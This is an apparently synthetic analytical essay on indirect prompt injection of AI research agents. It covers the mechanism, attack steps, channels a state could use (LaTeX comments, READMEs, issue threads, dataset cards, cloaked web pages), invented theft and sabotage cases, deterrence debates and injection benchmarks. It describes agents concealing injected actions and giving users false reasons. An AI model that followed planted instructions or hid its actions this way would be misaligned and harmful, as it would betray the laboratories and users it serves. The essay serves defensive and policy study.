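# Prompt injection of AI research agents through the papers, code and web pages they read

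## What prompt injection is and why research agents are open to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. Someone other than the software's operator writes text that the model will read, and the model follows instructions in that text as though the operator had given them. Machine-learning researchers now give parts of their work to AI agents, which read papers, code and web pages written by strangers while having access to private code and computing clusters. A stranger who puts instructions in something an agent reads may be able to use that access.

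An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a code repository. Chu (2026) adds in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and changes its surroundings, whereas a bare model takes one input and returns one output. A research agent reads literature, writes code, and runs and analyses experiments.

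### One stream of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To make an agent, a developer writes an ordinary program around the model. The program puts the operator's standing instructions at the start of the sequence, followed by the user's request and a description of the tools, and the model continues from there. When the model writes a tool call, such as a command to fetch a page, the program runs the command and appends the result to the same sequence, which the model then continues. After a few hours, the sequence may contain a dozen papers, some source code, many error messages and a forum thread, along with the operator's two paragraphs of instructions.

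*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A vulnerable website inserts whatever a visitor types as a username directly into a database command. An attacker can type a name, a punctuation mark that closes the name, and a second command that deletes a table, and the database runs both commands. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as a command.

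Willison hoped for a parameterised prompt along the same lines. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 variant already took instructions and input separately, and that the attack still worked on it. By April 2023 Willison thought the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures. David C explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database handles commands and values differently, so an engineer can enforce the distinction, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

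Developers use special tags to separate the operator's text, the user's text, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools, and they train the model to treat tool output as information and never as an order. No mechanism outside the model enforces this learned behavior. The survey *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful but not "a hard security boundary".

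Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a test that uses 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and some data. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction, once in the instruction part and once in the data part, and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it carries out the inserted instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues devised the measure in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024). They found no model with high separation, and the usual remedies (careful prompts, further training) either helped little or made the models less useful. They tested early-2024 models answering single questions, so the scores are out of date.

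The more recent *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gets closer to the cause. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. On average, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with the tags removed, and 85% with everything wrapped in the tag for user text. The role it detected depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on the tags. One conversation is thin evidence, but the same measure predicted behaviour elsewhere. Across 1,000 attempts to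 make an agent send out secret data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found least role confusion to 70% where it found most.

Ye and colleagues also argue that current models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks, not by knowing where the text came from. The evidence for this is less direct. They infer it largely from other groups' findings that human testers and adaptive attacks, which are revised based on the model's responses, get past models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a model's good score on known attacks is weak evidence that it will resist a new one.

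### From direct to indirect injection

The first examples were pranks. Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate into French a sentence that told it to drop the task and print a taunt, and it printed the taunt. Days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied automatically to any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to threaten the president. By then Willison was writing, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In November Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, systematically studied attacks that divert the model to another goal and attacks that make it reveal its instructions. They found that simple handwritten inputs were enough for both.

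All of these are direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read while working for somebody else, and never interacts with the system directly. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it. The planted text is the payload, and the kind of content that carries it, such as a CV, paper or web page, is the channel.

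*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and tested it on real products. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. When the researchers put a payload in a part of the page that browsers do not display, the chatbot tried to coax the user into revealing their real name, in a scenario where the attacker is a state looking for journalists. The payload stated the goal, and the model came up with the small talk itself. The researchers used local pages, so these tests did not cover getting a search engine to find the payload. An attack on GitHub Copilot, the code-completion tool, through comments in an imported package worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs.

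Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the user, who is the attacker in direct injection, becomes the victim in indirect injection, and that one poisoned page can reach everyone whose software retrieves it. They also note two ways in which the comparison with SQL injection understates the problem. An injected model can reach whatever the application can reach, whereas SQL injection mostly stays inside the database. SQL injection also gives the same result every time, while the same prompt injection payload may work on one run and fail on the next, which is why tests of prompt injection report success rates.

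### A research agent's day

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, offers an open-source research agent called ml-intern. The company's own announcement, Roucher's *ml-intern*, describes an agent that reads papers, follows their citations, repairs and creates datasets, runs training jobs, debugs the failures and starts again. KDnuggets' *Getting Started with Hugging Face ML Intern* adds that it searches GitHub and launches jobs on graphics processors. A laboratory might make such an agent privileged by giving it access that outsiders lack, namely write access to a private repository, cloud credentials and the right to start jobs on a cluster. In an invented but ordinary example, its user asks whether a newly published optimiser would help the laboratory's model.

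| What the agent reads | Who wrote it | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| The paper, and several that it cites | The papers' authors | Writes the method into the private repository |
| The README (the front-page instructions) of the authors' code | That project's maintainers | Installs the package and runs its scripts |
| An issue thread about a crash it has just hit | Anyone with an account | Edits the configuration and tries again |
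| A dataset's description page | Whoever uploaded the dataset | Downloads, filters and trains on the data |
| A blog post on tuning the optimiser | Whoever runs the site | Starts a batch of jobs on the cluster |
| The logs of those jobs | The laboratory's code and every outside package that prints to the log | Reports to the user and proposes the next run |

The user wrote only one sentence of this text. The rest came from outside, apart from some of the log lines. Unless the surrounding program has trimmed the sequence, it still contains the issue thread the agent read in the morning when the agent starts jobs in the afternoon.

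In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, a perspective article on researchers who direct agents in plain language, Feng and Liu (2026) argue that prompt injection takes a different form in this setting than in a consumer chatbot because "the corpus is the input". A chatbot can answer many questions without opening a web page, but an agent can't survey a literature without reading it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, says that Codex runs with the internet off by default and advises users who turn it on to allow only the domains they need. That is sensible for fixing a bug in a codebase whose dependencies are already installed. A research agent, however, needs the domains where strangers publish, so its users can't block all outside documents as they could for a coding agent. Its defenses have to work with those documents already in its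 context.

### Who writes it, and whose agent reads it

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a census of hidden text on GitHub, sorts channels by who writes the text and whose agent reads it. A project's maintainers write its README, and visitors' agents read it, such as a coding assistant asked to add the library to a program. An attack through a README needs a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users, or somebody who has taken over a maintainer's account. Anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue, the public form for reporting a bug, and the maintainers' own agents read it. These include triage agents that label and sort new reports, agents that review code, and agents that run tests with access to a shell and secret credentials. An attack through an issue harms the project itself and doesn't need a dishonest maintainer.

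The answer to that question also determines what counts as an attack. An instruction telling a project's triage agent to skip an issue is ordinary configuration if the project wrote it, but an attack if an outsider planted it.

A research laboratory's agents read the READMEs of other people's projects, and if the laboratory has public repositories, its triage agents also read issues that anyone can file. The day in the table adds a case between these two, in which an agent reads an issue thread in someone else's project because it has hit the same bug. Anyone can post in that thread, and the agent reading it has privileges on its own laboratory's systems.

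### The six steps of an attack

A payload must get through six steps before it helps an attacker. Its chance of success is the product of its chances of passing each step, given that it passed the earlier ones. If each chance were 50%, one attempt in 64 would succeed. Brodt and colleagues instead divide the attack into seven stages borrowed from the study of malware. They treat everything up to the payload's arrival in the model's input as one stage and cover what happens afterwards in more detail. For research agents, much of the uncertainty lies in that early part, which is a reason to split it.

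1. Somebody places the payload. How hard this is depends on the channel: an account for an issue, a maintainer's rights for a README, a whole paper for a paper.

2. The agent retrieves it. In the experiments of *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a payload with no added text to match it to likely searches never surfaced, on any dataset. With such text, a collection of 8.8 million documents gave no more protection than a small one, and the outcome depended on how closely the genuine documents already matched the query. *SearchInject* (2026) likewise counts a planted page's arrival in the model's input separately from a hijack, which requires the model to be seen carrying out the planted task. Each occasion on which an agent reads a payload is an exposure. An agent that follows a citation, or that a user has pointed at a particular issue, skips the search ranking altogether.

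3. The payload survives conversion to text. Software turns a PDF or a web page into plain text before the model gets it, and may drop a hidden passage on the way. It may also do the attacker a favour, since white lettering on a white page comes out as ordinary words. Most agents on GitHub receive the raw file, hidden comments included.

4. The model obeys. Arrival guarantees nothing, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. But Brodt and colleagues observe that a payload asking for something the model would do anyway may need no further trick, and for a research agent installing a package or editing a configuration is routine. Many tests start here, by handing the agent a page that already contains the payload, and the attack success rate they report (the share of attempts in which the agent does what the payload asks) takes the first three steps for granted. In data injection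 there is nothing to obey. The attacker plants false data that the agent trusts, and as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes, a plausible but subtly insecure code example is enough.

5. The action has an effect. David C's rule of thumb is that the worst case equals whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An agent that can only read and summarise can mislead its user. With cluster credentials it can do a good deal more, provided the command runs and the network lets the result out.

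6. Nobody notices, or not soon enough. For a stolen credential an hour may do, while a sabotaged experiment has to pass for a sound one until somebody relies on it. Concealment, where the agent's final report gives the user no sign that it followed an injected instruction, makes both easier. Feng and Liu describe a summary bent towards an attacker's view, a dataset quietly stripped of inconvenient rows, and a backdoor in the code. They offer these as possibilities and tested none of them. Their point is that the finished paper would show no trace of any of the three, and that most current research agents do not log where each piece of text came from in enough detail for anyone to find out later.

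## How a state could plant instructions that a laboratory's agents will read

An intelligence service that wanted to get an instruction through these six steps would start with public channels. This threat analysis describes what a state could do and does not show that any state has done it. The important questions about each channel are who can write there, whether anyone checks the text, whether a person looking at the page sees what the agent receives, and how an outsider could get a particular laboratory's agents to open the page.

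### Preprints and their source files

Machine-learning researchers post most of their papers on arXiv, a public server, before peer review or instead of it. A newcomer generally needs an endorsement from an established author in the field, and moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship but do not peer-review it. A state can employ trained researchers, who meet both requirements in the ordinary way when they have a real result to submit.

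A person reads a paper's PDF, but an agent may receive text extracted from the PDF, a web version, or the LaTeX source, the marked-up text from which the authors produced the PDF. arXiv lets anyone download the source of most papers. The source suits an agent because its equations stay legible, but it also contains the authors' comments, such as old drafts and notes to each other, which don't appear in the PDF. An instruction planted in a comment can therefore reach an agent even if many people have read the PDF carefully without seeing it.

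A laboratory's publications, talks and job advertisements show which problems it is working on. Its researchers will want to know about a paper that builds on their latest work and improves a score they care about, and they may well send an agent to read it. A genuine paper on the right subject also contains the text that makes a payload turn up in the agent's searches.

The drawback for the attacker is that arXiv keeps the earlier versions of a paper when its author posts a new one. The payload therefore stays on record beside the author's name, and a single reader who looks at the source can expose it.

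### GitHub repositories

The owner of a repository can publish anything in it without prior review. They could plant instructions in the README, code comments, documentation, or the instruction files that some coding agents load when they open a project. Besides hidden comments, Nakibly and Babo list invisible characters and formulas in the colour of the background as ways to keep text off the displayed page. Some formatting hides a README's text on package registries and documentation sites but not on GitHub, so the same passage can be hidden in one place and visible in another.

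An attacker targeting a particular laboratory can look in its public code for the outside packages it uses, then offer a better version of one or volunteer to help maintain it. Someone has already planted ordinary malicious code by helping to maintain a package. An account named Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to xz Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include, became a maintainer, and in 2024 released versions with a backdoor. An engineer found the backdoor while investigating why logins on his machine had become about half a second slower. Nobody has publicly established who ran the account.

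If a laboratory's agent is going to install a package anyway, an attacker can put hostile code in it and doesn't need prompt injection. Planted text still has some advantages. It can work on an agent that reads the project and decides not to install it. Scanners that look for malicious code are unlikely to flag an English sentence. A careful laboratory may also run outside code in a sealed environment while the agent that reads the documentation has tools outside it, in which case the text can reach more valuable access than the code can.

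### Issues and pull requests

Strangers can open pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, just as they can open issues. Maintainers can delete either, but an automated workflow may already have passed the text to an agent.

A state can reach a laboratory's agents directly through the laboratory's public repositories. Opening an issue there starts the triage agent, so the planted text doesn't need to rank in search results. The file that configures the agent is often public as well, so an attacker can learn its task and tools beforehand. One in five of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub named the target agent's real tools or output fields. They also found projects whose agents leave each other hidden notes in public threads. Some of these notes record approvals, and anyone who can comment can forge one. The attacker often gains little. A triage agent typically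 holds a token for the public project and perhaps some secrets used in automated tests, and it can reach little else if the laboratory keeps its public and private systems separate.

A state could plant instructions indirectly by replying to a thread about a crash in someone else's project. An agent that reads the reply may have access to its laboratory's computing cluster. But the state can't choose which laboratory encounters the error, and maintainers and other users can see the reply.

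### Model and dataset pages

Hugging Face lets anyone with an account upload a model or dataset with a descriptive page, called a card. The company scans uploads for malware and leaked passwords, but a card can contain a misleading instruction without containing either. Visitors see the formatted card and, for many datasets, a preview of some rows. An agent usually gets the card's raw file, and when it samples the data, it may read rows that no person has opened.

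Screening the data for instructions is hard because a collection of emails, forum posts or known prompt injections legitimately contains thousands of sentences that read like orders. A filter that removed them all would ruin the dataset.

An attacker could target a laboratory by publishing good data for a narrow task the laboratory works on, or a faster copy of an open model it is likely to compare with its own. The uploader can edit the dataset or model card at any time, so the page can stay free of planted instructions until many people use it.

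### Ordinary web pages

Nobody reviews an ordinary web page before it goes up. Its owner also controls how the server responds to each request, and can send one text to a browser and another to a program that fetches pages for an agent. A person who later opens the page to investigate may find nothing. Blogs that answer narrow technical questions attract agents with those questions, and project sites attract agents through links in papers. If the authors let a project site's domain lapse, whoever buys it gets the visitors who follow those links.

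A state that plants instructions on its own website can also see in the server's log which addresses fetched the page and when. GitHub gives a repository's owner only totals, and arXiv does not tell authors who downloaded their paper. The log won't always show that a laboratory's agent read the page, since many agents fetch pages through their provider's servers or read a search engine's stored copy. If a laboratory restricts its agents to approved sites, it will block unknown blogs first but will probably still allow arXiv, GitHub and Hugging Face.

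### What a state adds

A lone attacker can use every one of these channels. A state's advantages differ from step to step.

A state can afford to plant instructions in papers and code that are worth reading. It can pay researchers to publish sound papers for three years and plant instructions in the tenth one, or pay engineers to maintain a software library that people like. States already fund real machine-learning research, so this cover costs little. The same group can also publish a paper that links to a code repository, which links to a model page and a documentation site. An agent trying to reproduce the paper's method will open all of them.

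A state can more easily get a laboratory's agents to retrieve its planted text if it knows what the laboratory's people read and which tools they use. It can learn this through espionage. Infosecurity Magazine, summarising a September 2026 report by Google's threat intelligence group, describes a Chinese state group that targeted AI research at North American institutions, and extortion gangs that stole companies' prompts and agent skills (files that tell an agent how to do a task). Anyone who has these prompts and skills knows what the operator asked the agent to do and in what words.

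The state can test in advance whether an instruction survives conversion to text and whether a model obeys it. Common programs for converting PDFs to text are free, and anyone can rent the commercial models that many laboratories use. A team can try a thousand wordings in private and save the best one for the attack. If Ye and colleagues are right that models mostly resist attacks they recognise, a wording nobody has seen before would be a considerable advantage.

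If the target laboratory makes the model its agents use, every test an attacker runs on the laboratory's public service leaves the payload on the laboratory's servers, where staff might find it. The attacker could practise on open-weight models instead, but a payload that works on one model may not work on another, and the laboratory's staff may be using an unreleased model.

At the fifth step, a state can combine methods. One leaked password is of limited use to an amateur, but an intelligence service with trained operators can use it within minutes and may already have an insider or a foothold in the network. At the last step, the state benefits because the attack leaves investigators little to compare. Analysts usually attribute an intrusion by its characteristic tools and habits. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that these will become less distinctive as attackers adopt AI agents (an APT,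 or advanced persistent threat, is a well-resourced hacking group, often state-backed). An injected payload is a few sentences of English and contains even less that could identify its author, although the account or paper that carried it may do so.

### What a state still lacks

An attacker outside the laboratory does not know which model reads the document, how much of the document reaches the model, which tools the agent has, or when a person must approve an action. Good espionage would fill some of these gaps, but an intelligence service that can read a laboratory's internal configuration may already have the access it wanted from the injection.

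A state can't control when an agent will read the instructions it has planted in a paper or web page. An agent may read a preprint on the day it appears, eight months later, or never. In the meantime the laboratory may change models, and wording that worked in the state's tests may stop working. The state can choose when to activate a payload by editing a page it owns, but it can't make an agent read the page soon afterwards.

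Delivery is uncertain, and waiting for more exposures only partly solves this. Suppose each exposure has a small chance *s* of giving the attacker what it wants and a small chance *d* of leading somebody to discover the payload, which ends the campaign. If a single exposure can't do both, the chance that success comes first is *s*/(*s* + *d*). With *s* at 1% and *d* at 0.1%, the attacker succeeds first about 91% of the time, and with the values swapped, about 9%. More exposures bring the outcome sooner but don't change these odds. A patient attacker therefore needs payloads that go unnoticed when they fail more than payloads that often succeed.

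A state that hides instructions in GitHub text can't assume that a failed attempt will go unnoticed. Nakibly and Babo's detector processes about 4,300 items a second on one laptop-class machine, so it could scan their 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments in a little over nine hours. It extracts text that people can't see, so it would miss a visible payload that reads like ordinary documentation, though human readers might notice it.

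### Three aims, three routes

Which of these limits matter depends on what a state wants from a laboratory's agents. It might want to steal credentials, code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), corrupt the laboratory's code or experiments, or send the research in the wrong direction. The table traces one invented case of each.

| Step | Theft | Corruption | Misdirection |
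|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Engineers at a front company maintain a good data-loading library for a year. Its README then asks agents to attach their environment settings, which can include passwords, to a diagnostic report. | An account with a long record of helpful answers replies in a thread about a crash. The reply recommends a setting that stops the crash and slightly spoils training. | Two research groups with real records publish papers reporting that a promising training method stops working at large scale. It does work. |
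| Retrieval | An agent comparing loaders opens the README. | An agent hits the crash and searches for the error. | An agent surveying the field finds both papers. |
| Conversion | The agent fetches the raw file, hidden lines included. | The reply is plain text and survives. | Nothing is hidden, so nothing gets lost. |
| Obedience | The model must agree to send out settings that its developer trained it to protect. | The model must change a setting, which it does every day. | The model has no instruction to follow. It needs only to believe the papers. |
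| Effect | The network must let the report out, and the password must open something from outside. | The agent saves the setting in the private repository, and later experiments inherit it. | The laboratory drops the method or puts it off. |
| Nobody notices | The thief needs a few hours. | The results must look plausible until somebody acts on them. | Nobody repeats the large experiment. |

The theft case is the most likely to fail at the fourth and fifth steps, because the instructions request something suspicious and a firewall can block it. Its last step is easier than in the other cases. The target is usually a credential rather than the weights themselves, since a large model's weights run to hundreds of gigabytes or more and an agent copying them to an unknown address would be conspicuous. A password is only one line of text, but human operators would then have to use it to get the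 weights.

An instruction meant to corrupt a laboratory's research can look like an ordinary request, so the attacker's difficulty comes later, in doing damage that lasts. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, points out that developers track a model's performance closely during its main training run. If something spoils the run, they can go back to the last good checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. This is a good argument about large, expensive runs but a weaker one about the hundreds of small experiments that decide what goes into them. A sabotaged experiment may leave no earlier good result to go back to, and the sabotage is hard to notice. Most new ideas in machine learning fail when someone tries them, so a good idea that failed because of a bad setting looks like any other failure.

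Misdirection can also influence what a laboratory chooses to try. Feng and Liu describe a division of labour in which people still come up with the ideas and judge the quality of the work, while agents survey the literature under their guidance. The person who decides what to try may know the two papers only from the agent's summary. Fully automated systems such as The AI Scientist generate their own ideas, run the experiments and write the paper, so the false finding can shape the next experiment without anyone reviewing it.

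An attacker could mislead a laboratory's agent with an injected instruction, such as one telling it to describe a method unfavourably, but a false finding with no instruction in it may work better. Scanners have no payload to find, and training a model to ignore orders in documents does not help. A person who checks the paper sees exactly what the agent saw. The false finding works on any model, including one the laboratory has not yet released. If someone fails to reproduce it, the authors can say they made a mistake, which is common and not a crime. A false negative is also safer for the attacker than a false positive. A laboratory that believes a method works will run the experiment and discover the error, but one that believes it fails has a reason not to run it, especially when the check costs millions of dollars of computing time.

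The case against planting false findings is that they can't be aimed at a particular laboratory. The attacking state's own laboratories read the same papers, so it must either warn its researchers and risk a leak, or mislead them as well. Good laboratories already distrust published results and repeat the ones that matter to them. The literature also contains many honest results that nobody can reproduce, so the attacker would find it hard to tell whether two false papers had any effect. An instruction can at least name the file or project that the attacker wants changed.

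### The argument for sabotage

Corruption and misdirection both slow a rival down, and some strategists think the threat of this could keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and destroy itself and everyone else. Rivals will therefore sabotage any project that seems close to building it, and since each side knows this, neither gains by racing. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

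Their sabotage escalates in steps. It starts with spying, then moves to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run with few overt signs of an intrusion. Open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres come later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes model poisoning in a similar sequence and gives precedents, including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Planted instructions that corrupt experiments would count as covert sabotage. They require no insider or break-in, and they kill nobody.

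Most critics attack the general scheme, and several of their objections apply even more strongly to prompt injection. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the other side expect its project to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes it expect to regret the project even if it succeeds. MIRI considers denial calmer when it is credible, but doubts that sabotage can achieve it, because sabotage mostly causes delay. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI mentions, the American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides carried on more slowly, though MIRI admits that two games are a small sample.

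Prompt injection does poorly on MIRI's test of a credible capability, because a state has to show its rival that it can carry out the threat. Testing a missile doesn't make its design less useful, but a laboratory can learn from a demonstrated payload which document to remove and which wording to train its models against, making the attack less effective. Prompt injection does better on whether the rival believes the state is willing to act. A leader might hesitate to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country but would hardly hesitate to plant a misleading README, so the rival has every reason to think that the state would do it.

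### Whether a deniable attack can deter

The two camps disagree most about attribution. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which everybody can see a missile coming, knows who launched it and expects it to work. They argue that MAIM lacks this visibility and attribution, and they doubt that sabotage would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the comparison is wrong because MAIM is meant to stop a dangerous project before it finishes, not to avenge an attack. They argue that the risk of sabotage discourages a project whether or not anybody can name the saboteur.

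Anonymous sabotage may still deter by denial, because managers who believe that some share of their agents' results is false should expect less from racing ahead, whoever is responsible. But to deter by threat, a state must also make clear what the laboratory should stop doing, and it can't do that silently. If an experiment fails and nobody suspects sabotage, the laboratory fixes the bug and continues. If it finds the payload but can't tell who planted it, it still doesn't know which of its projects provoked the attack or whether stopping that project would prevent more. Hendrycks and colleagues require that each side's readiness to sabotage be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja add that, where other communication has failed, early escalations can signal that someone has crossed a line. That signal works only if the laboratory notices the attack and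 can identify the attacker, and a deniable attack is designed to prevent both.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity by citing American generals, who have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how bad the attack would have to be. RUSI, a British defence institute, also recommends balancing ambiguity about red lines in cyber conflict with credible signals. But in both cases everyone knows who is making the threat, and the ambiguity is about when they would act. With prompt injection, the target may not know that anything has happened.

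A state could get around this by making the threat openly and keeping the details secret. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), notes that China might plant backdoors in American training runs, or only claim to have done so, and that either could stop the United States from trusting its own models in sensitive uses. The same bluff would work with documents. A government could announce that a rival's research agents had been following its instructions for a year. The laboratory would have trouble disproving this because, as Feng and Liu observed, most research agents keep no adequate record of where each piece of text came from. It might have to repeat months of work or have people check what agents now do alone. This seems to me the best case for prompt injection as a deterrent. But the bluff is so easy to make that laboratories would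 soon learn to ignore it unless the state offered a sample as proof, which would reveal one of its payloads.

The method is also hard to limit, because a payload in a public document reaches whoever reads it, including universities, hospitals and the attacker's own allies. A laboratory that finds one payload can't know how many others its agents have read, and may assume there were many. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough to time sabotage properly, and may attack over a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Prompt injection adds to this uncertainty, because the targeted laboratory can mistake an ordinary bug for sabotage, or the reverse. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that covert AI-enabled activity could turn a minor crisis into a major war without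 the usual intermediate steps.

### Theft and delay

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has wrecked, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because the state must divert money and effort from research to protection. Prompt injection could slow a laboratory in a similar way, since a laboratory that restricts what its agents read, or has people approve their work again, gives up some of the speed it adopted them for.

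Nobody knows how much planted documents would slow AI development. Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that sabotage of all kinds will slow it by at least six months. He multiplies the probabilities that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it (70%), that China then acts (60%), and that the United States backs down (60%). The attacks he lists range from cyberattacks on training runs to nuclear detonations in the upper atmosphere. Planted documents would be among the mildest, and they seem unlikely to cause a six-month delay unless combined with harsher attacks.

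Planted instructions are much better suited to theft. A thief wants deniability, doesn't much care when a password arrives, and has no message to send. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could very likely steal a leading model if it wanted to, and could stay competitive that way. A commenter defending MAIM under their article counts the theft of weights as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. On that view, a state that steals the weights has less need for other sabotage.

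The same deniability makes the attacker hard to deter. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that an aggressor holds back only if it thinks it might get caught. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States declare in advance how it would respond to the theft of model weights or attacks on AI infrastructure, for example with sanctions. This might work against a break-in that investigators can trace, but it is difficult to impose sanctions over a comment from an anonymous account. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that in cyber conflict generally, states can easily work through proxies, and a successful defence does not discourage attackers from trying again.

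The literature on MAIM is ambivalent about protecting AI projects from sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became immune to covert sabotage, rivals could threaten each other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney accordingly lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour. Whether or not this argument holds for data centres, it is a poor reason to leave research agents open to planted instructions. Planted instructions are a weak deterrent, so a laboratory that blocks them does little to reduce deterrence, and it protects itself from criminals as well as states.

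In other RAND work, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem better able to withstand attack (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*), and Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances (*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). For a laboratory that relies on research agents, resilience would include recording which documents each agent read and repeating important experiments from clean code. Both measures would also catch honest mistakes, but only repeating experiments helps against a false paper.

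## Controlled tests of how often current models obey planted instructions

Researchers have measured the fourth of the six steps, whether the model obeys, far more often than the others. Published success rates range from 0% to more than 90%. Some of that spread comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from the task, the attacker's skill and the number of tries, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing those conditions.

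### From fixed benchmarks to live attackers

Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped later tests. Zhan and colleagues' InjecAgent covered a wide range of tools and sorted attacks by intended harm. Debenedetti and colleagues' AgentDojo put agents in simulated environments and measured whether they followed the planted instructions and whether they still finished the user's task. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that neither benchmark covers coding agents or agents that operate a screen, or checks whether the agent's reply reveals the attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *AgentCanary* to simplified tools because mock services can't reproduce the side effects through which agents do harm, such as changed files and altered memory.

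Fixed tests also become less useful as models approach the best possible score. Anthropic retired an older benchmark called Agent Red Teaming because Claude models had nearly saturated it, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news service that summarised the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model). OpenAI dropped two of its own older injection tests for the same reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

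More recent tests use new attacks or an attacker that adapts. OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models, partly because common tests had become saturated (*GPT-Red*, 2026). Li and colleagues' AgentCanary gives agents real tools and lets attacks unfold over long tasks. It scores separately whether harm resulted, whether the agent noticed the attack and whether it finished its job. Across twelve models, agents that avoided harm often hadn't recognised the attack. Passing a test because the agent happened to do something else is weak evidence that it would resist next time.

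### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a three-week public competition called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

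In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent is given an ordinary task. The participant adds text in a set place and tries to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant controls a marketing email in the inbox and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Eighteen scenarios use agents that call tools in areas such as shopping, health and finance, fifteen use coding agents, and eight use agents that operate a graphical interface with mouse and keyboard.

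In all but seven scenarios, participants also had to conceal the injection. A program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply, which had to show no sign of the injection and, in some scenarios, had to give the user a false reason for what the agent had done. The other seven scenarios used only the program's check.

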